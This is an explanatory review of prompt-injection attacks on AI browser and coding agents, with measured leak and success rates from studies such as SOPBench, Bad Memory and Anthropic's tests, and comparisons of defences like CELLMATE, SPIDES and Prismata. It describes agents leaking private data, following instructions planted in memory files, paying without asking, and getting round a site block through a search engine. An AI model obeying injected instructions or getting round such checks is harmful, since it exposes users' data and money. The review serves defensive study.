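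Better resistance to prompt injection would not reliably stop this attack, because the forged request arrives through the same channel as the user's own requests. The attack requires a serious browser flaw, so it is much harder than planting text on a page. But Lee and colleagues count at least one suitable Chrome flaw every two months, on average, from 2023 to 2025. Vendors fix such flaws quickly in Chrome itself, but Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium, Chrome's open-source base, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. Lee and colleagues did not test the large vendors' own browsers, whose code is closed.

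### How often data crosses

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attempts were too few to show how often an agent would carry data to the wrong site. In June 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues published SOPBench, a benchmark that measures this. It pairs "source" pages, which hold private data, with "sink" pages, where the data might end up. The sources fall into ten categories, including banking, email and pharmacy accounts, and the sinks into five, modelled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Nearly all the pages are synthetic, which keeps real users' data out of the tests.

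In the main test, the user first asks the agent to do something on the source page that involves private data. The user then goes to the sink page and asks the agent to do an ordinary task, such as replying to a comment. The attacker has planted text on the sink page to make the agent write the private data there. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so the results leave out partial leaks. They ran each of the 50 pairs of categories 100 times on three open-source agents, but only three times on Comet and Atlas, which they had to operate by hand.

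Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three runs per pair are too few to compare one pair with another, but the totals leave little doubt that the weakness was common in both products.

Comet had declined to follow the crude page instructions in the University of Washington study, but it followed SOPBench's handwritten injections more than half the time. In the earlier study, neither Comet nor Atlas in agent mode could read a tab from another site. That restriction gave no protection in SOPBench, because the private data was already in the agent's history when the agent reached the sink page.

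Leak rates varied widely with the type of sink. Atlas leaked data in 29 of 30 runs on forms but only 12 of 30 on GitHub-style pages. With GPT-5.4, the open-source agentic browser BrowserOS leaked data in 3% to 42% of runs on Reddit-style pages, depending on the source, and in 81% to 100% of runs on forms. The attacker can control everything on a form but only a post or comment on the other sites, which may explain part of the gap. Forms are also meant to collect information, so a request for personal details looks less out of place there. When a program revised the injections after each failure, BrowserOS's leak rates on Reddit-style pages rose to between 31% and 73%.

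SOPBench also includes a test with no attacker. The researchers embedded a source page in a sink page, and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and put the summary in a text box. BrowserOS copied private data into the box every time, with all three models. An injection filter could not have prevented this, because the test contained no injection.

The 100% rate is specific to that arrangement, which should be rare if most sites with private data prevent other sites from embedding them. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained an injection. Deliberate attacks in SOPBench, however, did work in ordinary browsing.

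### Whether the boundary between sites is the right one

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that restoring the same-origin policy for agents would be neither sufficient nor necessary. It would be insufficient because a single site mixes content from people with different interests. A shop's page can contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card details, all with the same origin. A malicious review could lead an agent to post the user's account details in a public comment on the same site without moving any data between origins.

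Trail of Bits had already demonstrated a leak of this kind. A malicious direct message on Instagram led an agent to collect contact names and pieces of other messages from the user's account. The agent could send them to an outside address or, if it had a tool for using the page, through Instagram's chat. Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, but that would not block a leak through the chat.

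Zverev and colleagues also argue that the policy would not be necessary, because many useful tasks require moving data between sites. A user choosing a laptop might ask an agent to gather specifications from several shops and put them in a notes app. On the test websites the researchers built, 22 of the 56 ordinary tasks involve such transfers. They criticise SOPBench because all its attacks cross between sites. They would prefer to track who wrote each part of a page and who is allowed to read it.

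The objection counts against treating the same-origin policy as a complete defence, but it does not weaken the evidence that agents carry private data to places their users did not intend. It is harder to decide where the boundary should lie. Browsers can enforce the boundary between origins because every page's address includes its origin, but the address does not show which parts of the page a stranger wrote.

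### Memory and the same problem over time

An agent can also carry content from one site to another when the visits are weeks apart, because many products save past conversations or facts about the user. Near the end of their experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals Alice liked. It listed seven, drawn from pages they had visited at different times. If one of those pages had maliciously named a false animal, Comet, Atlas or Gemini might have added it to the list just from reading the page, without any injection.

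A false phone number would be more serious. Suppose a user opens a phishing site that imitates their bank and displays the attacker's number. Even if the agent recognises the page as fake, it may be unable to tell which of the numbers in its memory came from that page when the user asks for the bank's number much later. Roesner and Kohlbrenner raise this possibility without testing it, though they did see ChatGPT mix up which page a remembered fact came from.

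*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers used a manipulated document or web page to make an assistant store false information about its user, which resurfaced later. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests whether agents retain instructions from outside content, including images on web pages, and follow them in a new session after the original content is gone.

How long a planted memory lasts depends on the design of the memory system. *MemoryDojo* (2026) followed agents through as many as 60 sessions. Most systems retrieved the planted content less often as sessions passed, but in Letta, which supplies a core memory to the model in every session, the retrieval rate stayed above 50%. In four of the systems tested, planted content also affected tasks on subjects the attacker had not targeted, though less often.

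*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study that Roesner co-wrote, tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both store project notes and user preferences in text files, and load some of these memory files automatically at the start of every session. An ordinary injection affects an agent when it reads the malicious page, but an instruction saved in a memory file can affect the agent every time it loads the file.

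The researchers planted a malicious instruction in a file, gave the agent a routine task, and tested each model ten times on each instruction. One instruction told the agent to add code that would expose the user's private login key. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in 80% of trials and GPT-5.2 in 30%, while the stronger Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. Another instruction told the agent to recommend a particular credit card. GPT-5.5 complied in every trial, GPT-5.2 in 40%, Haiku in 10%, and Opus in none. The card instruction looks much like a real preference, so it has fewer signs of an attack. These rates do not show which goal is easier to achieve in general, because the researchers put each instruction in a different file.

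An agent can refuse an instruction without removing it. In a longer test with two attack sessions, Opus 4.7 never followed the instruction about the key but left it in the file in all ten trials, while GPT-5.2 removed it in every trial. With the credit card instruction, Opus 4.7 typically warned the user and asked whether to delete the lines. The instruction therefore remains for the next session, which may run on a weaker model if the user is near a usage limit.

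An attack can also make itself easier to repeat. Haiku's compliance with the key instruction rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the second. The researchers attribute the rise to code Haiku had already written, which made the same request look normal. In another case, GPT-5.2 failed to recognise the danger in an instruction to install software with known flaws, and copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace.

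The rates are only rough because each case was tried ten times in an invented workspace, and both companies have since released newer models. The researchers also planted the instructions themselves. They rarely succeeded in getting an agent to write malicious outside content into its own memory files, apparently because the agents treated those files as more privileged. An agentic browser that saves conversations automatically may lack that protection, since a page's false claim can enter the history without the agent deciding to store it.

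## Limits built around the model

Training and classifiers are meant to keep a page from deceiving an agent. Other defences limit the harm a deceived agent can do, since some page is assumed to succeed eventually. They apply least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives a program only the access its task requires.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed bow tie under $50 from an online shop where the user has an account and a saved card. A dishonest seller has planted a malicious review on the shop's site, and it deceives the agent. The agent might then do any of the following:

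- open the user's email on another site and send its contents to the seller
- misuse the shop account, for instance by changing the password or posting the card details in a public reply
- buy something that costs far more than $50
- buy the seller's counterfeit bow tie for $45 instead of the best-reviewed one

The counterfeit purchase is the hardest to prevent, because it needs no more access than the task itself does.

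### Separate sessions and restricted sites

The simplest limit is to keep the agent out of the user's accounts. Brave runs its AI browsing feature, still in early testing in May 2026, in a separate browser profile with its own cookies and logins. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in the discontinued Atlas browser, in which the agent could not use the user's existing cookies. OpenAI's cloud browser also starts without logins. In each case the agent has no access to the user's email, so the malicious review cannot expose it.

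An agent in a separate session can compare bow ties, but it cannot pay with the saved card until the user logs in to the shop in that session. After that, the agent can misuse the shop account, overspend or buy the counterfeit. Isolation protects only the accounts that the task doesn't need, but it doesn't depend on detecting malicious pages.

Vendors also block whole categories of site. Anthropic's extension could not visit financial sites during its 2025 pilot, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. It now asks for permission before opening them and blocks others, such as adult and piracy sites, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*. Anthropic admits that its list of blocked sites probably misses some. The newer rule makes the extension more useful for banking but relies more on the user's judgement. Neither rule affects the bow tie task, because ordinary shops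 are not in these categories.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stricter, optional setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the web, including live web access. OpenAI introduced it for businesses in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It suits people who handle sensitive information, but an agent can do little shopping without live web access.

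*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, a limit Google designed for Chrome that changes with each task. When the agent wants to use a website, a separate gating function checks whether the site is relevant to the user's request. The agent may read every approved site but may click and type only on some of them. The gating function receives no page content, so the malicious review cannot make it approve the user's email site for a bow tie purchase. Chrome also hides embedded pages from unrelated sites, such as advertisements, from the model. If the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

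Google first shipped a simpler version, which tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome still read embedded pages from other sites. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, identifies a further gap. Many sites run scripts from other companies, and when such a script writes text directly into the page, the browser treats the text as the site's own. Iqbal found that browsers misattribute 58.7% of third-party elements to the site across 1,270 real pages.

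A list of allowed sites cannot block harmful actions on a site the agent needs for its task, such as a shop. Chrome therefore adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which can veto actions that do not serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of each proposed action but no unfiltered page content. Brave uses a similar checker and warns that an attacker can still influence it indirectly, because the checker's input comes from an agent that a malicious page may have manipulated.

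### Rules for individual requests

A rule that lets the agent order a bow tie but not change the password has to distinguish between actions on the same site. Clicks are a poor basis for such a rule because a click at the same point on the screen can open a photograph on one page and place an order on another. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *CELLMATE* that when they blocked an agent's command for opening a particular website, the agent found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

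CELLMATE instead checks HTTP requests, the messages that a browser sends to a website's server. Placing an order sends the shop a recognisable request, whichever buttons led to it. The shop must publish an "agent sitemap" that lists these requests and what each one does. The shop or another trusted party also supplies a menu of policies, such as "allow purchases up to a given amount".

Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and the menu of policies, but no untrusted content, and selects the fewest policies the task needs. The user confirms them, and a browser extension then refuses every request the policies do not allow. For the bow tie, the agent could look at products, fill the basket and place an order if the total on the checkout page is at most $50. A price limit alone would permit two orders of $49 each, so CELLMATE can also limit the number of orders.

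These rules block the email theft, the misuse of the shop account and the overspending, but they allow the counterfeit purchase. Meng and colleagues accept that no permission system can prevent the misuse of an action it permits. An agent allowed to post comments, for example, can write anything in them.

CELLMATE also restricts what users can ask for. It rejects a request to "purchase a coffee maker" because the request does not name a shop. In a test of policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, three models chose exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time. On the 32 shopping tasks that also required values such as a price limit, the models got everything right 81% to 97% of the time. Some mistakes gave the agent too much access, and others would have stopped it from finishing the task.

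The larger obstacle is that websites would have to write and maintain the sitemaps. The researchers wrote one by hand for GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and it covered 51 operations. Where a sitemap is incomplete, only the agent's existing defences protect the user.

### Tracking where information came from

CELLMATE would approve an order for a bow tie whether the agent chose it based on the shop's data or because of instructions in a malicious review. SPIDES, a system that Zverev and colleagues proposed as an alternative to restoring the same-origin policy, tracks which source influenced the choice.

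The operators of trusted websites give each part of a page two labels. The first, $I$, is "trusted" if the operator vouches for the content and "untrusted" otherwise. The second, $R$, lists who may receive the content. The shop would label its product descriptions trusted and public, and the reviews untrusted and public. It would label the saved card details trusted and list only the user and the shop as recipients.

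SPIDES also keeps a running label, $(I_{\text{ctx}}, R_{\text{ctx}})$, for everything the agent has seen during the task. It starts as trusted and public. Whenever the agent opens a page, SPIDES replaces a piece of content with a placeholder if

$$(I_{\text{ctx}} = \text{trusted and } I = \text{untrusted}) \quad \text{or} \quad R_{\text{ctx}} \not\subseteq R.$$

When content would make the running label stricter, the system replaces it with a placeholder. For example, the agent can see that a bow tie has a review but not what the review says. The agent can send the placeholder to an isolated model that has no tools, and the answer comes back as another placeholder. It can also reveal the text, but then the running label becomes untrusted for the rest of the task.

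The running label determines what the agent may do without asking the user. SPIDES assumes that the user may be logged in to any trusted site, so clicks and form submissions there need approval if untrusted content could have influenced them. An action that only sends data can go ahead if no untrusted content influenced it, or if everyone who would receive the data is allowed to have it.

In the bow tie task, the agent could choose by average star rating and buy without asking the user for approval if the shop computes the rating itself and labels it trusted. If the agent has to read the reviews, the user must approve its later clicks on the shop's site, from filling the basket to paying. The design therefore covers all four harms, including the counterfeit purchase, but it relies on user approval to do so.

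SPIDES relies on accurate labels even more than CELLMATE relies on its sitemaps. It treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public, so if the shop forgets to label its reviews, SPIDES treats the malicious one as the shop's own text. It lists recipients by whole website, so it cannot always distinguish a private message from a public comment on the same site. Its rules also let an agent that has seen no untrusted content send private data anywhere, so they do not prevent leaks caused by the agent's own mistakes.

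### The web entanglement problem

Few websites have a reason to write sitemaps or labels for agents yet, so a defence that works on existing sites has to determine what each button does. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) calls this difficulty the "web entanglement problem". An email program's "send" command has a fixed meaning, known in advance, but a click on a web page might buy the bow tie, reply to the malicious review or open an advertisement. The defence has to read the page to find out which, and the page contains the attacker's text, which can mislead a defence built on a language model just as it misleads the agent.

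Prismata reduces how much of the page the defence has to read. A web page is a tree of nested elements, so a button may sit inside a box, which sits inside a section of the page. Villa and Tan call the chain of elements from the top of the page down to the button its critical path, and they observed that this path rarely includes anything a stranger wrote. Prismata gives a language model only the path and the user's task, and uses the model to decide whether the task needs the button. The malicious review is not on the path to the account settings button, so it cannot influence that decision, and Prismata disables the button.

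Sometimes a stranger's text does lie on the path, so Prismata also reads each chain from the top, one level at a time, and looks for signs that user content is about to begin, such as a "Reviews" heading. Once it finds one, it cannot give anything further down a higher level of trust. This rule comes from Kenneth Biba's 1977 model of data integrity. Prismata removes user content that the task does not require and makes the rest read-only, so the agent can read the bow tie's reviews but cannot reply to them.

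To check these assumptions, the researchers examined 5,664 saved pages containing 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1.2% of the pieces had something below them in the tree that an agent could click or fill in, and only 94 cases had no warning sign beforehand. Language models identified the untrusted content and the warning signs, so the counts include any mistakes they made.

Prismata needs nothing from the shop, but it controls only which buttons the agent can use, not what the agent buys with them. It sets no spending limit, and Villa and Tan treat fake reviews as a problem for the shop's moderators. Prismata also reads only text, so instructions inside images can still reach an agent that works from screenshots.

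Iqbal objects that labels inferred by a language model depend on the same judgement that attackers exploit. In tests of Untrusted Content Masking, an earlier defence that hides strangers' text, a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%. Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created each element and shows the model one element at a time, so that text in one element cannot direct a click on another. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could only trigger a request for the user's consent. Showing elements separately disrupted 3.7% of tasks. However, INTACT trusts everything the site's own server delivers, which on many shopping sites would include customer reviews.

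### Fixing the plan before reading any page

An agent could also avoid the entanglement problem by deciding what to do before it sees a page. *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) argues that web agents should work this way by default. An ordinary agent reads untrusted text while choosing its next action. In the alternative, called compile-then-execute or compile-and-execute, a model turns the user's request into a program, and the computer then runs that program on the website.

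For the bow tie, the program would search the shop, discard anything over $50, sort the rest by rating, and buy the first result. It treats reviews as data, much as a parameterised query treats a customer's search term. The program has no step that opens the user's email or changes the password, so a review cannot make it do either. If a step has to interpret free text, for example to find complaints about the clasp in reviews, the program can call a model that has no tools and only returns an answer.

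Piet and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. Control-flow hijacking makes the agent take actions outside its task, while outcome manipulation changes the result of the task the user asked for. A fixed program prevents control-flow hijacking but not outcome manipulation. The seller could still get the counterfeit chosen by inflating its rating, a tactic that would also fool many human customers.

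The method needs a list of everything an agent can do on a website, because the program cannot refer to a button that nobody has seen yet. If a model looked for the button while the program was running, content on the page could mislead it. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built such lists by hand for a system called Baya. They started from the interfaces that websites already offer to other software, which are often incomplete. Their test forum's interface was enough for only a third of the tasks there, so they filled the gaps with scripts that operate the browser. An agent could explore sites and build the lists automatically, but any injection it encountered might end up in an interface that Baya trusts.

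Programs written without access to the website often fail at first, and Baya's model can revise each one up to three times. It receives only restricted error messages during revision, because page text in an error message would give attackers a way to reach the model.

Some requests cannot be turned into a fixed program. If a user tells the agent to find the boss's latest email and do whatever the boss asks in it, the agent has to take new instructions from a message. Piet and colleagues found no such request in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. They judged that 81% of its tasks needed no model while the program ran. Benchmark tasks are usually better defined than real requests, so the share of everyday tasks that need no model at that stage is probably lower.

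### How the designs performed

Each group tested its own design, with these results:

| Design | Attack test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CELLMATE | 12 scripted attacks on GitLab | 0 of 12 with the defence | Not measured |
| SPIDES | 56 attacks on 28 purpose-built websites, with five models | 58–96% without, 0% with | 58–91% without, 67–86% with |
| Prismata | Three kinds of pop-up attack on WebArena sites | 85.5% without, 0.7% with | 29.9% without, 26.6% with |
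| Baya | 84 attacks from the WASP benchmark, with three models | 16.2% for an ordinary agent with the same interface, 0% for Baya | 66.7% for the ordinary agent, 77.8% for Baya |

The attackers differed too much for the table to rank the designs. Meng and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and they wrote scripts that pursued the attacker's goals directly, such as deleting a project. Every goal required an action that the policies forbade, so the test confirms that CELLMATE enforces its rules but does not measure what an attacker could do with permitted actions.

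In most of the SPIDES attacks, the researchers likewise chose the agent's actions themselves once an injection reached its model. The result therefore depends little on how well a model resists injections, and better-worded attacks should not change it much. In the same test, 53% to 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, a defence from the SOPBench researchers that asks the user before data moves to a different site. Many of the attacks stayed within one site, which supports Zverev and colleagues' argument that the boundary between sites is not enough.

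Researchers tested Prismata against real injections aimed at a working agent. In a smaller test on 20 tasks, they adapted the attacks to the defence, and none succeeded.

The attack test provides the least evidence about Baya. WASP plants injections on a code-hosting site and a forum, and current models rarely carry them out in full. The 16.2% is the share of cases in which the ordinary agent took any step towards the attacker's goal. The agent completed attacks in only one of the six combinations of model and site, where it did so 5.6% of the time. Baya's design is a stronger argument for it, because the model that plans the task never reads a web page.

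The loss of task success was modest where researchers measured it. With SPIDES, three of the five models completed 5 to 11 percentage points fewer tasks, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as before, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 9 points more. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some tasks that showed the model login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid the details. Running the models with SPIDES cost roughly twice as much as running them without it. With Prismata, the agent completed 3.3 points fewer tasks, or about one in nine of those it could otherwise finish. During attacks, however, Prismata raised the share of tasks completed from 4.5% to 23.0%.

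Baya did better overall than agents without its restrictions, including one that used only the browser and completed 55.1% of tasks. Chow and colleagues suggest that writing a program from well-described operations may be easier for models than choosing one action after another. On the shop's administration pages, however, the ordinary agent with the same interface did better than Baya with two of the three models. Baya also took about 327 seconds and cost $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for that agent, and these figures exclude the work of building the interfaces.

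### Asking the user

Most of these defences leave some decisions to the user. Approval works best for rare, serious actions that a person can easily check. In Google's illustration, the Chrome agent shops for a T-shirt, stops at the payment page and asks the user to finish. A user who expected to spend $50 would probably notice a total of $2,000. The counterfeit bow tie is harder to catch, because the payment page shows a bow tie at an acceptable price.

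Asking for approval also helps only if the request comes at the right moment. Chrome checks a fixed list before the agent opens a banking or medical site, so a deceived model cannot skip the request. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". Iqbal describes an experiment in which researchers sent Perplexity's Comet to a fake Walmart site to order an Apple Watch. The agent sometimes entered the user's saved address and card details and paid without asking.

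Brave decided against asking for permission on each site because, in its experience, people learn to ignore warnings when prompts are frequent and uninformative. It asks only when its checker flags an action as risky.

Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes users can choose from. Manual mode asks before every action, automatic mode uses a safety check to approve most actions, and "Skip" mode runs without questions or checks. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, purchases and other irreversible steps require the user's approval, but "Skip" mode appears to remove this protection.

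Habitual approval also weakens some of the research results. Zverev and colleagues assumed that the user always recognises an unsafe request. SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. A real user who had just approved several harmless clicks on the shop's site might approve the harmful one too. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner would also succeed if the user consented without looking closely.

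Turning approvals off also makes some attacks harder to notice. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that another browser extension could fake the click that starts a built-in task in Claude for Chrome. With approvals off, the task could then read the user's data silently.

The timing of the question may matter as much as the number of questions. CELLMATE asks once, before the agent opens any page, and shows the user the proposed permissions and the $50 limit. At that point, no attacker has had a chance to influence the question, and the user has only just described the task. If the agent asks in the middle of the task, it has already read the page, and the details a user would check, such as the seller's name, may have been written by an attacker. However, permissions approved at the start stay fixed, so if the best-reviewed bow tie turns out to cost $52, the agent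 cannot buy it until the user raises the limit.

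## How often attacks succeed in tests and appear on the open web

An injection harms a user only if the agent comes across it and then follows it. Researchers and vendors have published many measurements of how often agents follow injections, usually as attack success rates, but far fewer of how often agents come across them.

### What a success rate counts

A typical test consists of scenarios, each of which gives the agent an ordinary task, such as sorting an inbox, and the attacker a goal, such as having a private message forwarded. The attacker usually gets several attempts at each scenario. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios with 10 attempts at each, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 3%. The success rate per scenario is 5% if all 30 successes fall in the same five scenarios, and 30% if they fall in 30 different ones.

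Some testers instead report the chance that at least one of the first $k$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$, that would be

$$P(k) = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 differ widely from this formula's predictions. The model was operating a graphical interface by looking at a screen and clicking, as many web agents do. According to VentureBeat, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. From that rate, the formula predicts about an 86% chance of success by the 10th attempt and nearly 100% by the 200th. The reported rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

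The formula fails because scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario $i$ has its own chance $p_i$, the expected share of $n$ scenarios that the attacker breaks within $k$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right].$$

This is never higher than what the simple formula gives for the average chance, and it can be much lower. If an attack cannot work in a scenario, more attempts there add nothing. Anthropic's later tests of this kind have 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14 and 57.1% is 8 out of 14. The February test therefore probably had 14 scenarios too, including three in which all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

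The gap is wider for a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the testing report published with the model in July, gives a success rate of 0.54% per attempt for graphical interfaces. By the simple formula, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario would break about two-thirds of the scenarios, but the attacker broke only one of 14. All the successes, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, were in that scenario, where roughly 7.5% of attempts worked.

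Success rates can vary widely between tasks, so an average of 1% does not mean that 100 attempts will break most of them. An attacker who finds a weak task has a much better than 1% chance of success on each attempt.

### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures for agents in a browser. The table gives the main ones, as shares of attempts or test cases.

| Published | Model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
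|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot of the Chrome extension | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Known techniques, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Same as above | 3.70% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
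| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.09% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Same as above | 2.64% | 0% |

The rates without safeguards alternately fall and rise from top to bottom. Anthropic changed the attacks, scenarios, safeguards and model settings between tests, so the rates do not form a trend.

For the first test, Anthropic let the agent act without asking for approval. It separately tested four attack types specific to browsers, including hidden form fields, and its new safeguards cut their success rate from 35.7% to 0%. The November test used a different attacker, a program that tries and combines techniques already known to work. Against this program, the pilot's original safeguards reduced the success rate on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, compared with 1.4% for the newer safeguards.

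The newer safeguards also became less effective when the attacks changed again. On the harder test that Anthropic described in August 2026, they lowered the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 17.6% to 16.7%, stopping about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the earlier test, they had stopped more than four-fifths. Anthropic changed the model's reasoning settings and the grading between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

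Comparisons within a single test are more informative. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same 129 scenarios in July, and improvements in the model itself cut the attack success rate without safeguards from 31.5% to 3.70%. However, the product has no setting without safeguards, because Claude Cowork, the agent software in which Anthropic ran the test, always scans incoming content for injections. The other column shows the strongest setting, auto mode, in which a second classifier also checks the agent's actions. Opus 5 reached 0% only in this mode. The results don't include a rate for scanning alone.

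More capable models were not always safer in these tests. In July, without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but in 0.93% against the mid-range Sonnet 5. Letting a model reason at length before it acts also had inconsistent effects. For Opus 4.8, it raised the attack success rate from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test but lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03% in a test on coding tasks.

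When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as possibly related to hacking or biology, it can send the request to an older model than the one the user chose. In the September test, Anthropic counted 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without injection safeguards, but 20 of them succeeded against Opus 4.8 after such a switch. The one attack that got past auto mode in that test, in a session that began with Fable 5, also succeeded after a switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged all of them to be in low-severity scenarios.

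### What a result of zero means

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but the sample is too small to rule out a real weakness. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of all scenarios (at the 95% confidence level). Counting the 1,290 attempts instead would give a limit ten times lower, but it would be wrong because successes cluster in a few scenarios, so ten attempts at one scenario provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten.

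The scenarios are not a random sample either. For the September test, Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then ran them on its newer models. A model can do well on such a test because it resists injections in general, or because nobody has yet designed attacks for it. The test also doesn't show how auto mode would handle injections designed specifically to get past it.

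Companies tend to leave out these conditions when they quote the results. Anthropic tells users on a help page that its current configuration reduces attack success rates to less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8. That figure matches the July result with auto mode on, one success in 1,290 attempts. A reader could easily mistake it for the chance that an attack on their own browser will work.

Later Claude models have kept improving on most of Anthropic's tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported there. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reported one exception: the model had become worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in, such as a suspicious email they want to ask about. Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, followed in October. Pogorelec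 (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that it largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Most of its remaining weakness on that benchmark was in operating graphical interfaces.

### Comparing vendors

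Gray Swan's benchmark is one of the few that test several vendors' models against the same attacks. Gray Swan built it with model developers and UK and US government institutes, using attacks that people submitted in public competitions. The attacker tries to cause serious, irreversible harm, such as theft of private data, destruction of files or unintended payments.

The version in Anthropic's July system card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% against Muse Spark, which had the best result among other companies' models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the rates were 20.0% against Sol, the most capable version, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the rate for 15 attempts against Opus 5.

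By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% for the same Opus 5 model, and from 2.8%, as reported by The Decoder, to 6.5% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, 1.0%. Among models from companies other than Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

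Anthropic's lead is too large for small differences in method to explain, but the comparison has weaknesses. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards designed for prompt injection, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may add their own safeguards. If they do, the comparison favors those companies. But a model that people attacked in the competitions does worse on the resulting attacks, because they were tailored to it. For this reason, Anthropic warned in July that the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable, and in September it left out all the models that contestants had targeted.

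The overall scores also average over different kinds of work. Fable 5.1's 1.0% combines 0.0% for using software tools, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for operating a graphical interface. A web agent that works from screenshots is most like the last, so the overall score probably understates its risk.

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor tested some of them on business workflows, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, using attacks modelled on ones it had found in practice. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, and describes its benchmark as the only one known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, as Anthropic has in showing that its own are not. Even so, a model may be vulnerable however many attacks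 it has resisted, and one documented success is enough to show that it is.

### Attackers who adapt

Many tests replay a fixed list of attacks. These tests are easy to run and use the same attacks on every model, but they become outdated as vendors train against similar attacks. Anthropic retired one public benchmark in 2026 because its models had scored perfectly or nearly so for several releases. Other tests use an adaptive attacker, which changes the attack when it fails, as a determined criminal would.

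In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules) and prompt injections. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Perplexity's *BrowseSafe++* found the same pattern in web agents, where injections succeeded far more often once a program rewrote the ones that had failed.

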